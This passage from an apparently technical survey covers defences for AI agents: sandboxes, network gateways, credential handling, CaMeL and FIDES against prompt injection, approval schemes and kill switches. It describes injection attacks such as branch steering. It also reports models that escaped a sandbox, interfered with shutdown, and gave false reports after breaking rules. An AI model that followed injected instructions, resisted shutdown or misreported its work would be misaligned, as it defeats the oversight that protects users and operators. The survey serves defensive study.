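2. A builder program checks the agent's code against the manifest and puts the corresponding operations into the compartment. `RunUnitTest` is one of them. Starting an arbitrary program is not.
3. The agent calls `RunUnitTest` and presents a capability token. The token is tied to this agent, this manifest, this chain of requests and a resource budget, so that nobody can replay it or use it for another task.
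4. A policy component checks the token, the budget and the source of the data, then records the call.
5. The system runs the tests and returns a structured result.

The bottom layer is a minimal kernel that allocates isolated memory, schedules processor time, and records what was loaded so that others can verify it. It takes no requests from the agent. Its small size is meant to make it verifiable, which is Anderson's third requirement. The rest of the trusted computing base is larger. It includes the policy component, the builder, the library of operations and a gateway that handles all outside connections. The designers concede that the policy component is more complex than the kernel.

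Even if narrower operations replace system calls, an agent could still leak a secret by combining operations it is permitted to use. For example, it could fetch a confidential document, have a model summarise it and upload the summary. AgenticOS would therefore label data by source and track it from one operation to the next. Its designers accept that an agent could still leak small amounts of information, for instance through its choice of wording.

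`RunUnitTest` is harder to secure because it has to execute code that the agent has just written, and that code can contain anything. AgenticOS moves the general power to run programs from the agent to the system, but the system still has to isolate the tests, probably with one of the existing sandboxes.

The AgenticOS paper presents a "conceptual architecture" and reports no prototype or measurements. According to the paper, operations in AgenticOS would likely be slower than ordinary system calls because each passes through several components. Existing software would need changes to run in the compartment.

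### A scale for enforcement strength

Vendors use the word "sandbox" for everything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project, tries to make their claims comparable by scoring each product on seven layers, including isolation, resource limits, files and network. For each layer it rates the strength of enforcement from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing enforces the limit.
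- 1: the limit is a convention that the program can ignore or switch off.
- 2: separate software enforces the limit, and the program can't get around it from inside, but an operator can change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- 4: the limit is structural, because the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox or the hardware keeps it apart.

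A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the limit can distinguish between resources. A sandbox can score high on one layer and low on another. The cloud service E2B gets 4 for isolation because it uses microVMs, but 1 for handling secrets because the agent can read them.

The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, assigns a strength to each common mechanism. Applied to the repair agent's test run, it gives these scores:

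| How the tests run | Isolation | Resource limits |
|---|---|---|
| Under the developer's account, with no limits | 0 | 0 |
| Container with cgroup limits | 2 | 3 |
| Namespaces with Landlock or seccomp, and cgroup limits | 3 | 3 |
| gVisor with cgroup limits | 3 | 3 |
| MicroVM with fixed memory and processors | 4 | 4 |

Sandlock would score 3 for isolation but at most 2 for resource limits, because those limits depend on its supervisor rather than the kernel. AgenticOS would aim for 4, since the agent's compartment would have no general system calls, but there is no working system to score.

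The scores are only a ranking, so a 4 is not twice as safe as a 2. Some fit their definitions poorly. The guide gives cgroups a 3, although an administrator can change a cgroup limit at any time, which matches the definition of 2. It also caps any sandbox with an escape hatch at 1. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a careless approval can let a command run outside it. By that rule, Claude Code's isolation would arguably score 1, but the taxonomy gives it 3. *SideKernel* is more cautious and says that how a microVM compares with the Mac's built-in sandbox depends on the attacker being considered.

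TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026. It notes that nearly all the scores for the 26 products come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. The article also tries to score the sandbox that OpenAI's models escaped before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but the public accounts don't describe the sandbox's resource limits or file boundary. The scale is more useful for deciding what to ask a vendor than for judging its product.

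For the repair task, the third row of the table is a reasonable choice if the repository belongs to the developer and its dependencies are already installed. The tests get read access to the code, a temporary folder to write in, no network, a time limit, and enough memory for their usual peak. If the repository comes from strangers, or if many customers' agents share the machine, a microVM is worth the extra start-up time. The Sandlock paper recommends one for hostile code from several customers.

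Even a score of 4 covers only what happens during the run. The repaired branch has to leave the sandbox because it is the product of the task, and its code will later run on a build server or the developer's machine with whatever permissions it has there. In *Steerability via constraints*, code leaves the agent's environment in one direction only, through Git, and the developer fetches it by hand at the end of the day. The developer can therefore read the change before it runs anywhere outside the sandbox.

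## Limiting access to networks, credentials and outside services

The sandbox around the repair agent's tests controls only one machine. When a request goes to an outside server, that server's software handles it under permissions set by the server's operator. The developer may not be able to narrow those permissions or fix faults in the software. The server may also be connected to other systems. A code-hosting site, for example, can start builds and send notices to other companies' systems. Letting the agent contact a service therefore also gives it some of that service's access to other systems.

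Access to a single site can allow many harmful actions. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested browser agents against attackers whose goals on GitLab included deleting a project, creating an access token and adding an outsider as a collaborator. A network rule that permits GitLab permits all of these if the browser is logged in to an account with the necessary rights. Content on a permitted site can also be untrustworthy, because strangers can write there, for example in a GitHub issue or an Amazon review.

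### Four ways to limit the network

Blocking all network access is the strictest choice and the easiest to check. It suits code that needs nothing from outside, such as most tests, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends it as the usual setting for sandboxes that run generated code. The agent itself, though, usually needs some connection, if only to a model on a provider's servers.

The next choice is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks everything else. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design for Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines) in which the agent can reach only the cluster's name-lookup service, a gateway and one model provider. The list has to contain names because the numeric addresses behind them change. Allowlists also tend to grow. Meng and colleagues' example policy for shopping on Amazon has four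 additional entries, including image servers and Amazon's advertising system, and each entry expands what the agent can reach.

An allowlist of server names can't separate downloads from uploads when both use the same server. A gateway that inspects requests can tell them apart because it reads each request's type, address and content before forwarding it. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the gateway has to end the agent's connection and open a second one to the service. It can then read everything that passes, which makes it part of the trusted computing base. Anthropic had trouble with a network proxy it wrote itself, which is a reason to use well-tested software for the gateway.

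The fourth choice is to limit what the permitted service will do for the agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives a rule that runs inside the server controlling the cluster and rejects any request from an agent's identity to delete a running application or cut its copies to zero. Because the service itself enforces the rule, it still holds if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen token. Limiting the service's own outgoing connections is harder, because the developer can do that for a build server the company runs but not for a public website.

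The limits a job needs depend on what else the agent can access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* adopts the software developer Simon Willison's idea that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted text, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. Removing any one limits the damage. For instance, an agent could have access to the open web or to secrets, but not both. The design is plausible, but the paper reports no measurements of attacks or costs.

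### Rules on a browser's requests

ceLLMate is an inspecting gateway inside the browser that checks web requests instead of clicks. In preliminary experiments, Meng and colleagues tried blocking a website by banning the agent's navigation command, but this wrongly assumed that the command was the only route to the site.

A site's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a table that matches each kind of web request to an action such as "view cart" or "place order". They or another trusted party also write a library of permissions for these actions. A model selects the smallest set of permissions that fits the user's request. Like the policy-writing model in Conseca, it is given no untrusted text. The user confirms the set, which stays fixed until the user changes it.

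Selecting policies from a library is easier than writing them from scratch. Three leading models of late 2025 chose exactly the right set of policies for at least 94 per cent of tasks in each of shopping, travel and code hosting. They were less reliable at filling in details such as a spending limit, with 81 to 97 per cent of the shopping tasks fully correct. A rule that allows purchases up to $50 would allow two purchases of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests and permit only one.

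Meng and colleagues tested the gate separately from the model's resistance to attack by replacing the agent with scripts that directly pursued 12 attack goals on GitLab. The active policy allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate and 14.94 to 16.02 seconds with it, depending on sitemap length. This slowdown of 7.25 to 15 per cent is usually small compared with the time the model takes.

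ceLLMate does not inspect WebSockets, the open connections that many sites use for live updates. If a sitemap is incomplete, the missing actions are no safer than they were before. Like other permission checks, ceLLMate also can't judge what a permitted comment contains.

### Credentials the agent never holds

Network rules control where an agent can send a request, and the credential sent with the request largely determines what it can do there. A credential is the password, key or token that a service uses to recognise the caller. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives each agent its own identity and never uses a shared default account. An administrator can then give the agent fewer permissions than the developer has, identify its actions in the service's logs and cancel its access without affecting anyone else.

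The rights attached to that identity should be narrow and short-lived. A token can be valid for only one service and expire after a few minutes, whereas a leaked fixed key may work for months. An agent can still delete a project within seconds, before the token expires, so the token's permissions matter more than its lifetime. When the agent works for a user, the token can name both of them, and the service can allow only actions that both are permitted to take. This addresses the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone gets a program with more rights than they have to misuse those rights.

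The agent can use a credential without seeing it. It sends its request without the credential, and the gateway can check the request, add the credential and forward it. In the Kubernetes design, tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials, and the agent has no direct route to the server that controls the cluster. An agent that never receives a credential cannot copy it into a comment or a file, but every request that passes the gateway still carries the credential's full rights. If the gateway adds the developer's own password, hiding it from the agent does not stop the agent from merging code.

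### Labels that follow the data

With information-flow control, a gate decides whether to allow a request based on where its contents came from. SEAgent does this with labels on tools. In the full form of information-flow control, the system labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers, and the label carries over to every copy and anything computed from the data. Before data leaves the system, a gate checks the destination against the label.

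Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give exact rules for combining labels. If x and y are two documents and xy is a text made from both, then

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho can read one document, and Ben, Cho and Dee can read another. Only Ben and Cho are allowed to read a summary of both, so the agent can send it to either or both of them, but an attempt to send it to Ana fails. If each person can also edit the documents they can read, any of the four could have influenced the summary. A rule can allow a risky action only if everyone who might have influenced it is trusted.

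These rules would soon stop an agent built on a language model from taking any important action. Once the model has read an untrusted web page, nobody can be sure which of its later outputs the page influenced, so the system has to label all of them untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL, step by step

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing this work between two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the proposal into a complete system, CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the system after what he called "alarmingly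 little progress" on prompt injection.

Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. A simplified plan, adapted from an example in Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, would be:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
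```

CaMeL handles the request like this:

1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python before anyone reads the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It stores the messages in a variable, and the privileged model never sees them.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
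4. The interpreter attaches a tag to the address that records its sources and who may read it. Values computed from the address inherit the tag.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags to a policy function, which allows or refuses the call.

A planted message in the channel cannot add a step, such as forwarding the user's files, because the plan already exists. If the plan has branches, planted text can influence which one runs (branch steering). It can also make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan would then run as written but send the message to the wrong person, so the policy check in step 5 is also necessary.

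That check still depends on a good policy. A rule against recipients from untrusted sources would block both the attack and the legitimate message, since Bob's real address comes from the same channel. The user would have to confirm the address, or the plan would have to take it from a trusted address book.

### What the protection costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which one agent delegated work to four others. CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers set no policies for the tool calls, so these losses come from separating the two models and fixing the plan in advance. Real policies would also block some actions.

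Most failures occurred because the planner had to write the plan before anyone had seen the data. An ordinary agent can add a step in response to a result, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its plan. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the agent continued with its plan unchanged. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance. The researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results.

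CaMeL clearly helped some models. On a version of the AgentDojo benchmark that splits the work among several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of runs without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. The few remaining successes happened where one agent passed text to another. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, which makes CaMeL's drawbacks harder to justify on this benchmark. But the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and the researchers note that attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in a large public test.

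*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a less favourable result for CaMeL. In its AgentDojo run, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival system completed 59. The result may depend on how CaMeL's published code was adapted for the test. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents another rival design, found CaMeL much slower than simple filters. The size of these drawbacks is therefore uncertain, but tests of CaMeL should always report task success alongside blocked attacks.

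### Later changes to CaMeL

CaMeL checks each call as it comes up, so a plan may run for a long time before failing at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their system maps every path the plan could take, and a standard verification program searches for a path that breaks a rule. For example, if nobody may disconnect a computer without approval, the check rejects a plan that disconnects one without an approval step. The privileged model receives the path that broke the rule and can repair the plan. Because the map simplifies loops, the check can reject some safe plans.

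*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the method to agents that work from screenshots. The planner has to write its loops and branches before it sees the screen, and a separate vision model then identifies what is on it. Branch steering is a larger problem here because an attacker who can alter the buttons on a page may be able to trigger a planned action at a point where the user did not want it.

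Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding that the interpreter can also track trust incorrectly, leaving a trusted tag on a value that an untrusted condition determined. This fault is in the software rather than the idea, but until someone fixes it, the policy check can be wrong.

### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the agent

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, relies more on labels and less on advance planning. It keeps the ordinary loop, in which the model chooses its next call after each result, although Christodorescu and colleagues group it with CaMeL as a design that writes the solution as code. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still see the trusted parts of the result.

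The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the user wants the text of three emails sent to a colleague, the model can choose the tool and the recipient from the request alone, and the text goes straight into the message. If the next action depends on the content, such as creating a calendar entry only when an email proposes a meeting, a quarantined model can read the email and answer only yes or no. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but one bit is too little to carry a new instruction. A policy can therefore accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text.

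Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, without these restricted answers. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed:

| Protection | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding checks to an ordinary agent roughly halved its average usefulness across the four settings, from 84.3 to 41.9 per cent. Hiding data in variables raised the average to 50.0 per cent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES beat the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points. These models are old now, so current ones may do better, as they did with CaMeL.

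The security came from the checks. The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and 21 against FIDES without checks. With checks on, none succeeded against either. Hiding data mainly helps the agent get more work done under the same rules.

### Instructions found along the way

One objection to these designs is that a useful agent has to take instructions from what it reads. Several AgentDojo banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design. Based on Costa and colleagues' classification, the right actions in about 20 of the 97 tasks depend on what the agent reads, and 16 of those tasks are in banking and messaging. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it highly desirable that users not have to specify everything in their first request, but write that security mechanisms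 for this are not readily available.

One response is to accept a less capable agent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That may suit a bank's payment agent, but it works poorly for a coding agent, which has to read error messages and documentation to know what to do next.

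A company can make some of the instructions an agent encounters safer by reviewing a tool's documentation once and recording a fingerprint of the text, so that the agent accepts only the reviewed version. Browsers similarly check that a script from another site has not changed since the developer approved it. Fingerprints can't help with a new email, which no one has reviewed in advance. The policy can instead offer a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or sending an absence notice, and let the quarantined model pick one. The email can then influence which action the model picks but cannot add an action to the list.

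The objection is strong against a fixed plan but weaker against permissions that can be widened only with approval. The repair agent can follow an instruction in the repository's contributor guide to run a formatting tool before opening a pull request, because its existing permissions allow this. If it finds an instruction to install a new package in a comment on a web page, it needs a new permission, and a trusted person should decide whether to grant it.

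### A package registry for the repair agent

Suppose the failing test needs a newer version of a library. Developers usually download libraries from a package registry, a public server where many people upload code. An agent without network access could use the newer version only if someone had already installed it.

Adding the registry to an allowlist would let the agent complete the task but would grant far too much access. The agent could download any package a stranger had published, and installing a package can run its code. Many registries also accept uploads at the same address, so an agent with the developer's registry password could publish software in the developer's name.

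A gateway can allow downloads and refuse uploads. It can also limit downloads to packages and versions that the repository already lists, and check each file against a recorded fingerprint. The company can restrict access further by running a mirror, its own server with copies of approved packages. The agent would contact only the mirror instead of the registry, and the mirror would not need to fetch anything new at the agent's request.

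The following rules could be added to the repair agent's policy:

- The agent may download listed packages from the company's mirror during a separate installation step.
- It must ask the developer before adding a package or changing a version.
- Installation runs in a sandbox without secrets, and network access ends before the tests start.
- The gateway holds the token for the agent's branch and pull request, and the agent never receives it.

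The second rule applies here because the agent wants to change the library's version. The agent may have learned about the new version from a public web page, so its suggestion is untrusted. The system could let a quarantined model choose only from the versions already on the mirror. With eight versions, the page could influence the choice by at most three bits, since 2³ = 8. One of the eight might still contain malicious code, and the fingerprint would only confirm that the agent received exactly the file the company approved.

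## Keeping overrides and the controls themselves out of the agent's reach

If the repair agent asks to change a library's version and the developer agrees, the agent gains a permission. The developer's approval is one kind of override. Other overrides suspend a gate or halt the agent. Working systems need overrides because policies are sometimes too strict and gates sometimes break. But an agent that can use an override itself can lift its own limits, even when the gates work well.

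Widening permissions adds specific rights for one task, while the gate keeps checking everything else. The resource's owner should decide this, such as the maintainer for the repository. Suspending a gate is more dangerous, because every agent behind it can then do whatever its accounts and connections allow. A small operations team should hold that power, not the developer waiting for the agent to finish. Halting an agent usually only delays its work, so many people and automatic monitors can safely hold that power. Restarting the agent restores its permissions, so it counts as widening and needs the same approval.

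### Who may narrow and who may widen

These assignments follow the rule that a program may narrow an agent's authority automatically, but only someone outside the agent may widen it. Progent applies this rule to policy updates, and the rule suits the other overrides too. As with fail-safe defaults, the reason is that people notice a mistaken restriction sooner than a mistaken permission.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes automatic restrictions called circuit breakers. A breaker trips when the agent keeps failing to repair the same thing, when the gate keeps rejecting its requests, or when a change does not improve the reading that triggered the alarm. The system then hands the incident to a person.

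An agent may also be able to widen its authority indirectly, by changing the settings that determine a gate's rules. On some cloud platforms, settings on the agent's account help determine its cloud permissions, so in the Kubernetes design the team that runs the platform manages those settings. A similar problem arises if the repair agent's policy file is in the repository. The policy forbids editing that file, but it is safer to keep it somewhere the agent's account cannot write.

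AI companies' public documents nearly reverse the rule. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks and laws to model how a typical AI developer controls its internal coding agents. They found a named party with authority to expand a deployment but none with authority to scale it back. The documents also mention a power to pause or restrict agents without naming who holds it. Companies may have assigned these powers internally, but outsiders cannot check.

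### Rights on request, break-glass access and separation of duty

Companies faced the same problem with their own staff long before AI agents existed. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes the methods that Google's engineers recommend.

If administrator rights are granted only temporarily and on request, nobody holds powerful permissions permanently. When the system refuses an employee's request, it can issue a token for that refusal, which the employee can use to apply for temporary access. Employees can't get access this way if the authorisation system fails.

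Break-glass access, named after fire alarms, lets engineers bypass that system completely to repair it when it fails and wrongly refuses everyone. Barrett and colleagues would generally limit this access to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitor every use and test it regularly. The team might review each use at its weekly meeting. This can be difficult because a log may record that an engineer opened a command session but include little about what the engineer did there. Frequent use is also a sign that the normal tools lack something people need.

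Emergency access can still be narrow. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes releasing only the health records relevant to the patient's emergency. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) proposes emergency accounts that have no permissions of their own and can only request them. Several people must approve each request, and using the account immediately alerts the security team.

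Experts disagree about whether emergency actions should bypass the gate. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for approving agents' changes to computer infrastructure, argues that a bypass destroys the evidence needed to hold anyone accountable. The design would send emergency actions through the gate with narrower limits, short-lived approvals and a later review. That is the better choice when the emergency is elsewhere. A full bypass is still necessary, but only for repairing a broken gate, because an override that depends on the gate cannot do that.

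Separation of duty divides a dangerous action between people or programs so that neither can complete it alone. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a program distributes a configuration file to web servers, but someone else has to sign the file, so an attacker who takes over the program still cannot make the servers accept a malicious configuration. The same arrangement suits an agent's policy file. If the second party is a person, they must feel free to refuse, which is hard when a manager makes the request in person.

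Approvals from several people give less protection if they all use the same kind of centrally managed computer, because an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over the rest. Google's engineers suggest confirming very risky operations on a separate, secured phone. This matters even more with agents, because an agent that controls the developer's browser may be able to press the "approve" button. The approval should therefore come from a device the agent cannot operate. A second agent running on the same model is also a poor choice of approver, since both may make the same mistake.

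Agents can reasonably use the request method, provided someone else decides whether to grant the request. They should never have break-glass access, because its main safeguard is the later review. That review deters employees because they risk disciplinary action, which an agent doesn't face. An agent can also do a great deal of damage before the weekly review meeting.

### Approval of one exact call

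In the Kubernetes design, the gateway holds a call that needs approval and shows a person who requested it, the reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the result. The approval applies to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name and its arguments, and it expires. For the repair agent, an approval to correct the failing test might look like this:

```
approved: hash("edit_file", "tests/test_login.py", new contents)
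expires:  in 10 minutes
```

If the agent changes a single character of the new contents, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate requires approval again. A general approval to "edit the test" would let the agent show the developer a harmless correction and then make a different change.

A fingerprint and an expiry time do not stop the agent from repeating the same call before the approval expires. Repeating a file edit does no harm, but repeating a payment call could send the money twice. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) prevents this by giving each approval a number that works only once. The broker is a program that holds the powerful credentials so that the agent doesn't have to. It carries out a change only if the request matches a signed, unexpired and unused certificate, and only if neither the policy nor the affected resource has changed since the approval. For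 example, if an agent gets approval to open part of a network to a new service and someone then takes that part out of use, the broker refuses the request even though it still matches the certificate.

These checks typically added 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds on Amazon's cloud. The strictest comparison would send some agents back for approval unnecessarily. With it, the broker refused 4.2 per cent of requests in a simulation where the background changes included harmless edits to descriptions and labels.

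In the Kubernetes design, published in October 2026, whether an action needs approval also depends on its type and on the environment, such as production, the system that customers use, or staging, a rehearsal copy of it.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Propose a change | automatic | automatic | automatic, and a person reviews the proposal |
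| Make a change | automatic | automatic, with a notice | approval |
| Delete | approval | approval | refused |

The design lets an agent propose any change instead of making it directly, as the repair agent does with its pull request. An agent can therefore do most of its work in the top two rows of the table, which keeps prompts rare and should reduce approval fatigue. One of the design's sample rules does not quite match the table, because it refuses deletions by agents in every environment. A team that wanted to allow approved deletions in development would have to restrict that rule to production.

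Automatic reading in production is the weakest part of the table, because unnecessary reading was the most common kind of overreach in the Authorization Drift Benchmark. The sample rules limit reads to the areas assigned to the agent, so how well they prevent unnecessary reading depends on how narrowly someone draws those areas. The paper does not measure how many approvals the scheme would require in practice, leaving that to future work.

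### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

Exact approvals are useless if the agent can alter the program that checks them. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, published by ARYA Labs in June 2026, describes a design meant to prevent this. Its "kernel" is an authorisation program, not the core of an operating system. It must run in a separate process, sit on the only path to consequential actions, and fail closed. For every action it allows, it must also leave signed evidence that outsiders can check.

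The evidence requirement deals with an attacker who takes over the kernel and makes it approve everything. The kernel signs each entry in a log, and the operator signs the chain of entries with a second key that the kernel never holds. Anyone with the operator's public key can use the policy and the request to work out what the decision should have been, then compare that with the log. This can expose a false approval, but only after the action has happened.

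Requests pass through four enforcement points, each of which can refuse alone:

- A web server at the entrance catches requests that would otherwise bypass the application.
- A layer in the application checks every request to a protected function. This is the main enforcement point.
- A check at each tool examines the individual call.
- The software library that contacts the kernel refuses requests by itself when the kernel stops answering or returns errors.

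If a developer leaves out an enforcement point, the build fails. A background program also looks for allowed actions that did not pass through the expected points. These checks protect well against gaps in the installation, but not against a wrong decision by the kernel, because all the enforcement points rely on that decision.

The agent cannot start or keep acting without the kernel, so switching off the kernel also switches off the agent. This is why ARYA calls the kernel "unfireable". Engineers fix the kernel's functions when they build it, so an agent cannot add new ones while it runs. Some policy data can still change during operation, and an empty list of patterns in that data means "allow everything". The designers treat setting an empty list as a privileged operation, but it would be safer if an empty list meant "refuse".

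ARYA tested the kernel on a copy of its production system. That system is a world model, a program that represents how an environment behaves, and it can modify its own components. Normally it makes about ten such changes and stops. The company built an adversary that repeatedly tried to rewrite the protected core, including the policy and the kernel, and mixed these attempts with harmless changes. The company then repeated the test with the kill switch on, meaning the operator had set the system's permitted autonomy to zero. The 209 in the table follows by subtraction.

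| | Changes to the protected core | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, 1,000 attempts | 704 refused | 296 allowed |
| Kill switch on, 300 attempts | 209 refused | 91 refused |

In normal operation the kernel let the harmless changes through. ARYA found no bypass in another 6,240 requests, which included forged and reused authorisations. With the kill switch on, the kernel refused even a genuine authorisation from the operator.

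This is limited evidence, because a company was testing its own product against an adversary it had built. No outside team has yet attacked a live installation. The governed system was also a deterministic world model, not a language model, so the trial provides little evidence about an agent that reads each refusal and invents a new approach. The 704 refusals are not 704 independent tests, because fixed rules give the same answer to the same kind of request every time. The variety of attacks therefore matters more than their number.

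The paper states that its result covers only the kinds of attack tested, and that the trial measured the kernel's decisions without confirming that the approved changes lasted. The result also depends on the adversary being unable to read the operator's signing key or alter the environment of the component that stores the policy. It does not apply to a real installation where the adversary can do either.

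Misuse by the key holder is the most serious threat explicitly excluded from ARYA's scope. An operator who signs a malicious policy can authorise anything, although outsiders with the public key could detect it later. Requiring several signatures would apply separation of duty, but ARYA has only prototyped this. The kernel also does not prevent prompt injection, judge the text a model writes, or stop an agent from learning about the policy from the pattern of refusals. An attacker can cause an outage by overloading the kernel.

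### Halting an agent in time

In the Kubernetes design, the kill switch cancels the agent's identity, ends its sessions, cuts off its network and shuts down its running copies. Cancelling the identity should be enough even if the agent's process keeps running, because the gateway then rejects all its calls. This relies on complete mediation, since the agent could still use any path that bypasses the gateway.

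Cancelling a permission does not take effect immediately. He and Yu's broker took 2.6 seconds on average and at most 5.2 seconds to start refusing cancelled approvals, because it checks for cancellations every five seconds. An agent making ten changes a second could complete up to 52 in the longest of those delays. A temporary credential the broker has already obtained from Amazon's cloud also stays valid for 15 minutes, the shortest period the service allows, although it works only for a restricted set of actions. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* points out that cancelling an approval cannot undo a completed action. If the repair agent's branch has started a job on a build server, someone has to stop that job separately.

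People usually take much longer than the software. A halt helps only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < time until serious harm.

Carlucci and colleagues write that a kill command can come too late because the company's procedure delays it or because the warning does not reach the right person in time. They also question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is acceptable when agents act so fast. With that delay, a person who halts the agent can limit slow damage, but only a gate that checks actions beforehand can stop a deletion that takes one second.

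*SecODD* (2026), on autonomous cyber defence, applies a similar standard. A dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can both understand an action and override it in the time available. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that, for each person named as responsible for an agent, the company pick a real action and test whether that person can reject it, stop it and, where promised, reverse it. The company would also record the point after which stopping no longer helps. A manager who is officially in charge but lacks the necessary permissions would fail this test.

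### When stopping is harmful

A gate that fails closed causes an outage when it breaks. Google had such an outage on 12 June 2025, in a service that checks requests to its cloud products. According to the company's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, engineers had added a new check for usage limits two weeks earlier. The faulty code did not run during the gradual release because only a particular kind of policy change triggered it. When that change arrived, the check hit an error it could not handle, and customers' requests failed. According to a copy of the report posted by Ventrata, a Google customer, Google planned to isolate the check and make it fail open, so that requests would still go through if it broke.

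That is a reasonable choice for usage limits, since a few requests over a limit do little damage and the check affected an enormous number of customers. A gate for agents, however, may be the only thing preventing a deletion, and it can stop the agents without stopping everyone else. An outage of He and Yu's broker blocks all changes by agents, but human operators can have a separate emergency path. If the repair agent's gate fails closed, the test just stays broken a little longer.

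Failing closed is much harder to justify when the agent is in the middle of a task. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that stops managing a cooling system may let machines overheat. For such work, a halt should bring the system to a safe state, for example by undoing an unfinished database change or handing the cooling to a simple fixed controller. The operator has to choose those actions beforehand and let ordinary software carry them out, because an agent that could decide what counts as a safe finish could keep working and claim it was finishing safely.

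Attackers can also exploit automatic halts. Someone who can provoke repeated refusals can trip a circuit breaker, and if the agent is defending a network, stopping it may be all the attacker wants. Narrowing an agent's authority is therefore usually, but not always, safe, and a critical task needs a backup that takes over when the agent stops.

### Accepting a halt and being unable to prevent it

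AI safety researchers call a system's willingness to let people halt and correct it "corrigibility". The off-switch game, a mathematical model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, shows one way it could arise. Suppose an agent believes that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Letting a well-informed person stop the action if it is harmful is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent prefers not to disable the off switch. If the agent is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring, and it may expect a loss if it thinks the person might stop a good action by mistake.

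*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* aims to build the ability to halt an agent into the installation, so that it works even if the agent has no reason to defer. There is some evidence that this is necessary. In tests by Palisade Research, which the paper cites, leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism within their reach, sometimes even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

The paper overstates its approach in describing it as supplying corrigibility, because an external halt does not make an agent willing to accept correction or to report honestly on its work. An agent that cannot block the switch can still influence the person who controls it, for example by describing an unauthorised change as routine. Some agents in Fayyazi and colleagues' tests gave false reports after knowingly breaking a rule. The people who can halt an agent therefore need the gate's own records of what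 the agent did, stored where the agent cannot edit them.

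## Passing permissions between agents

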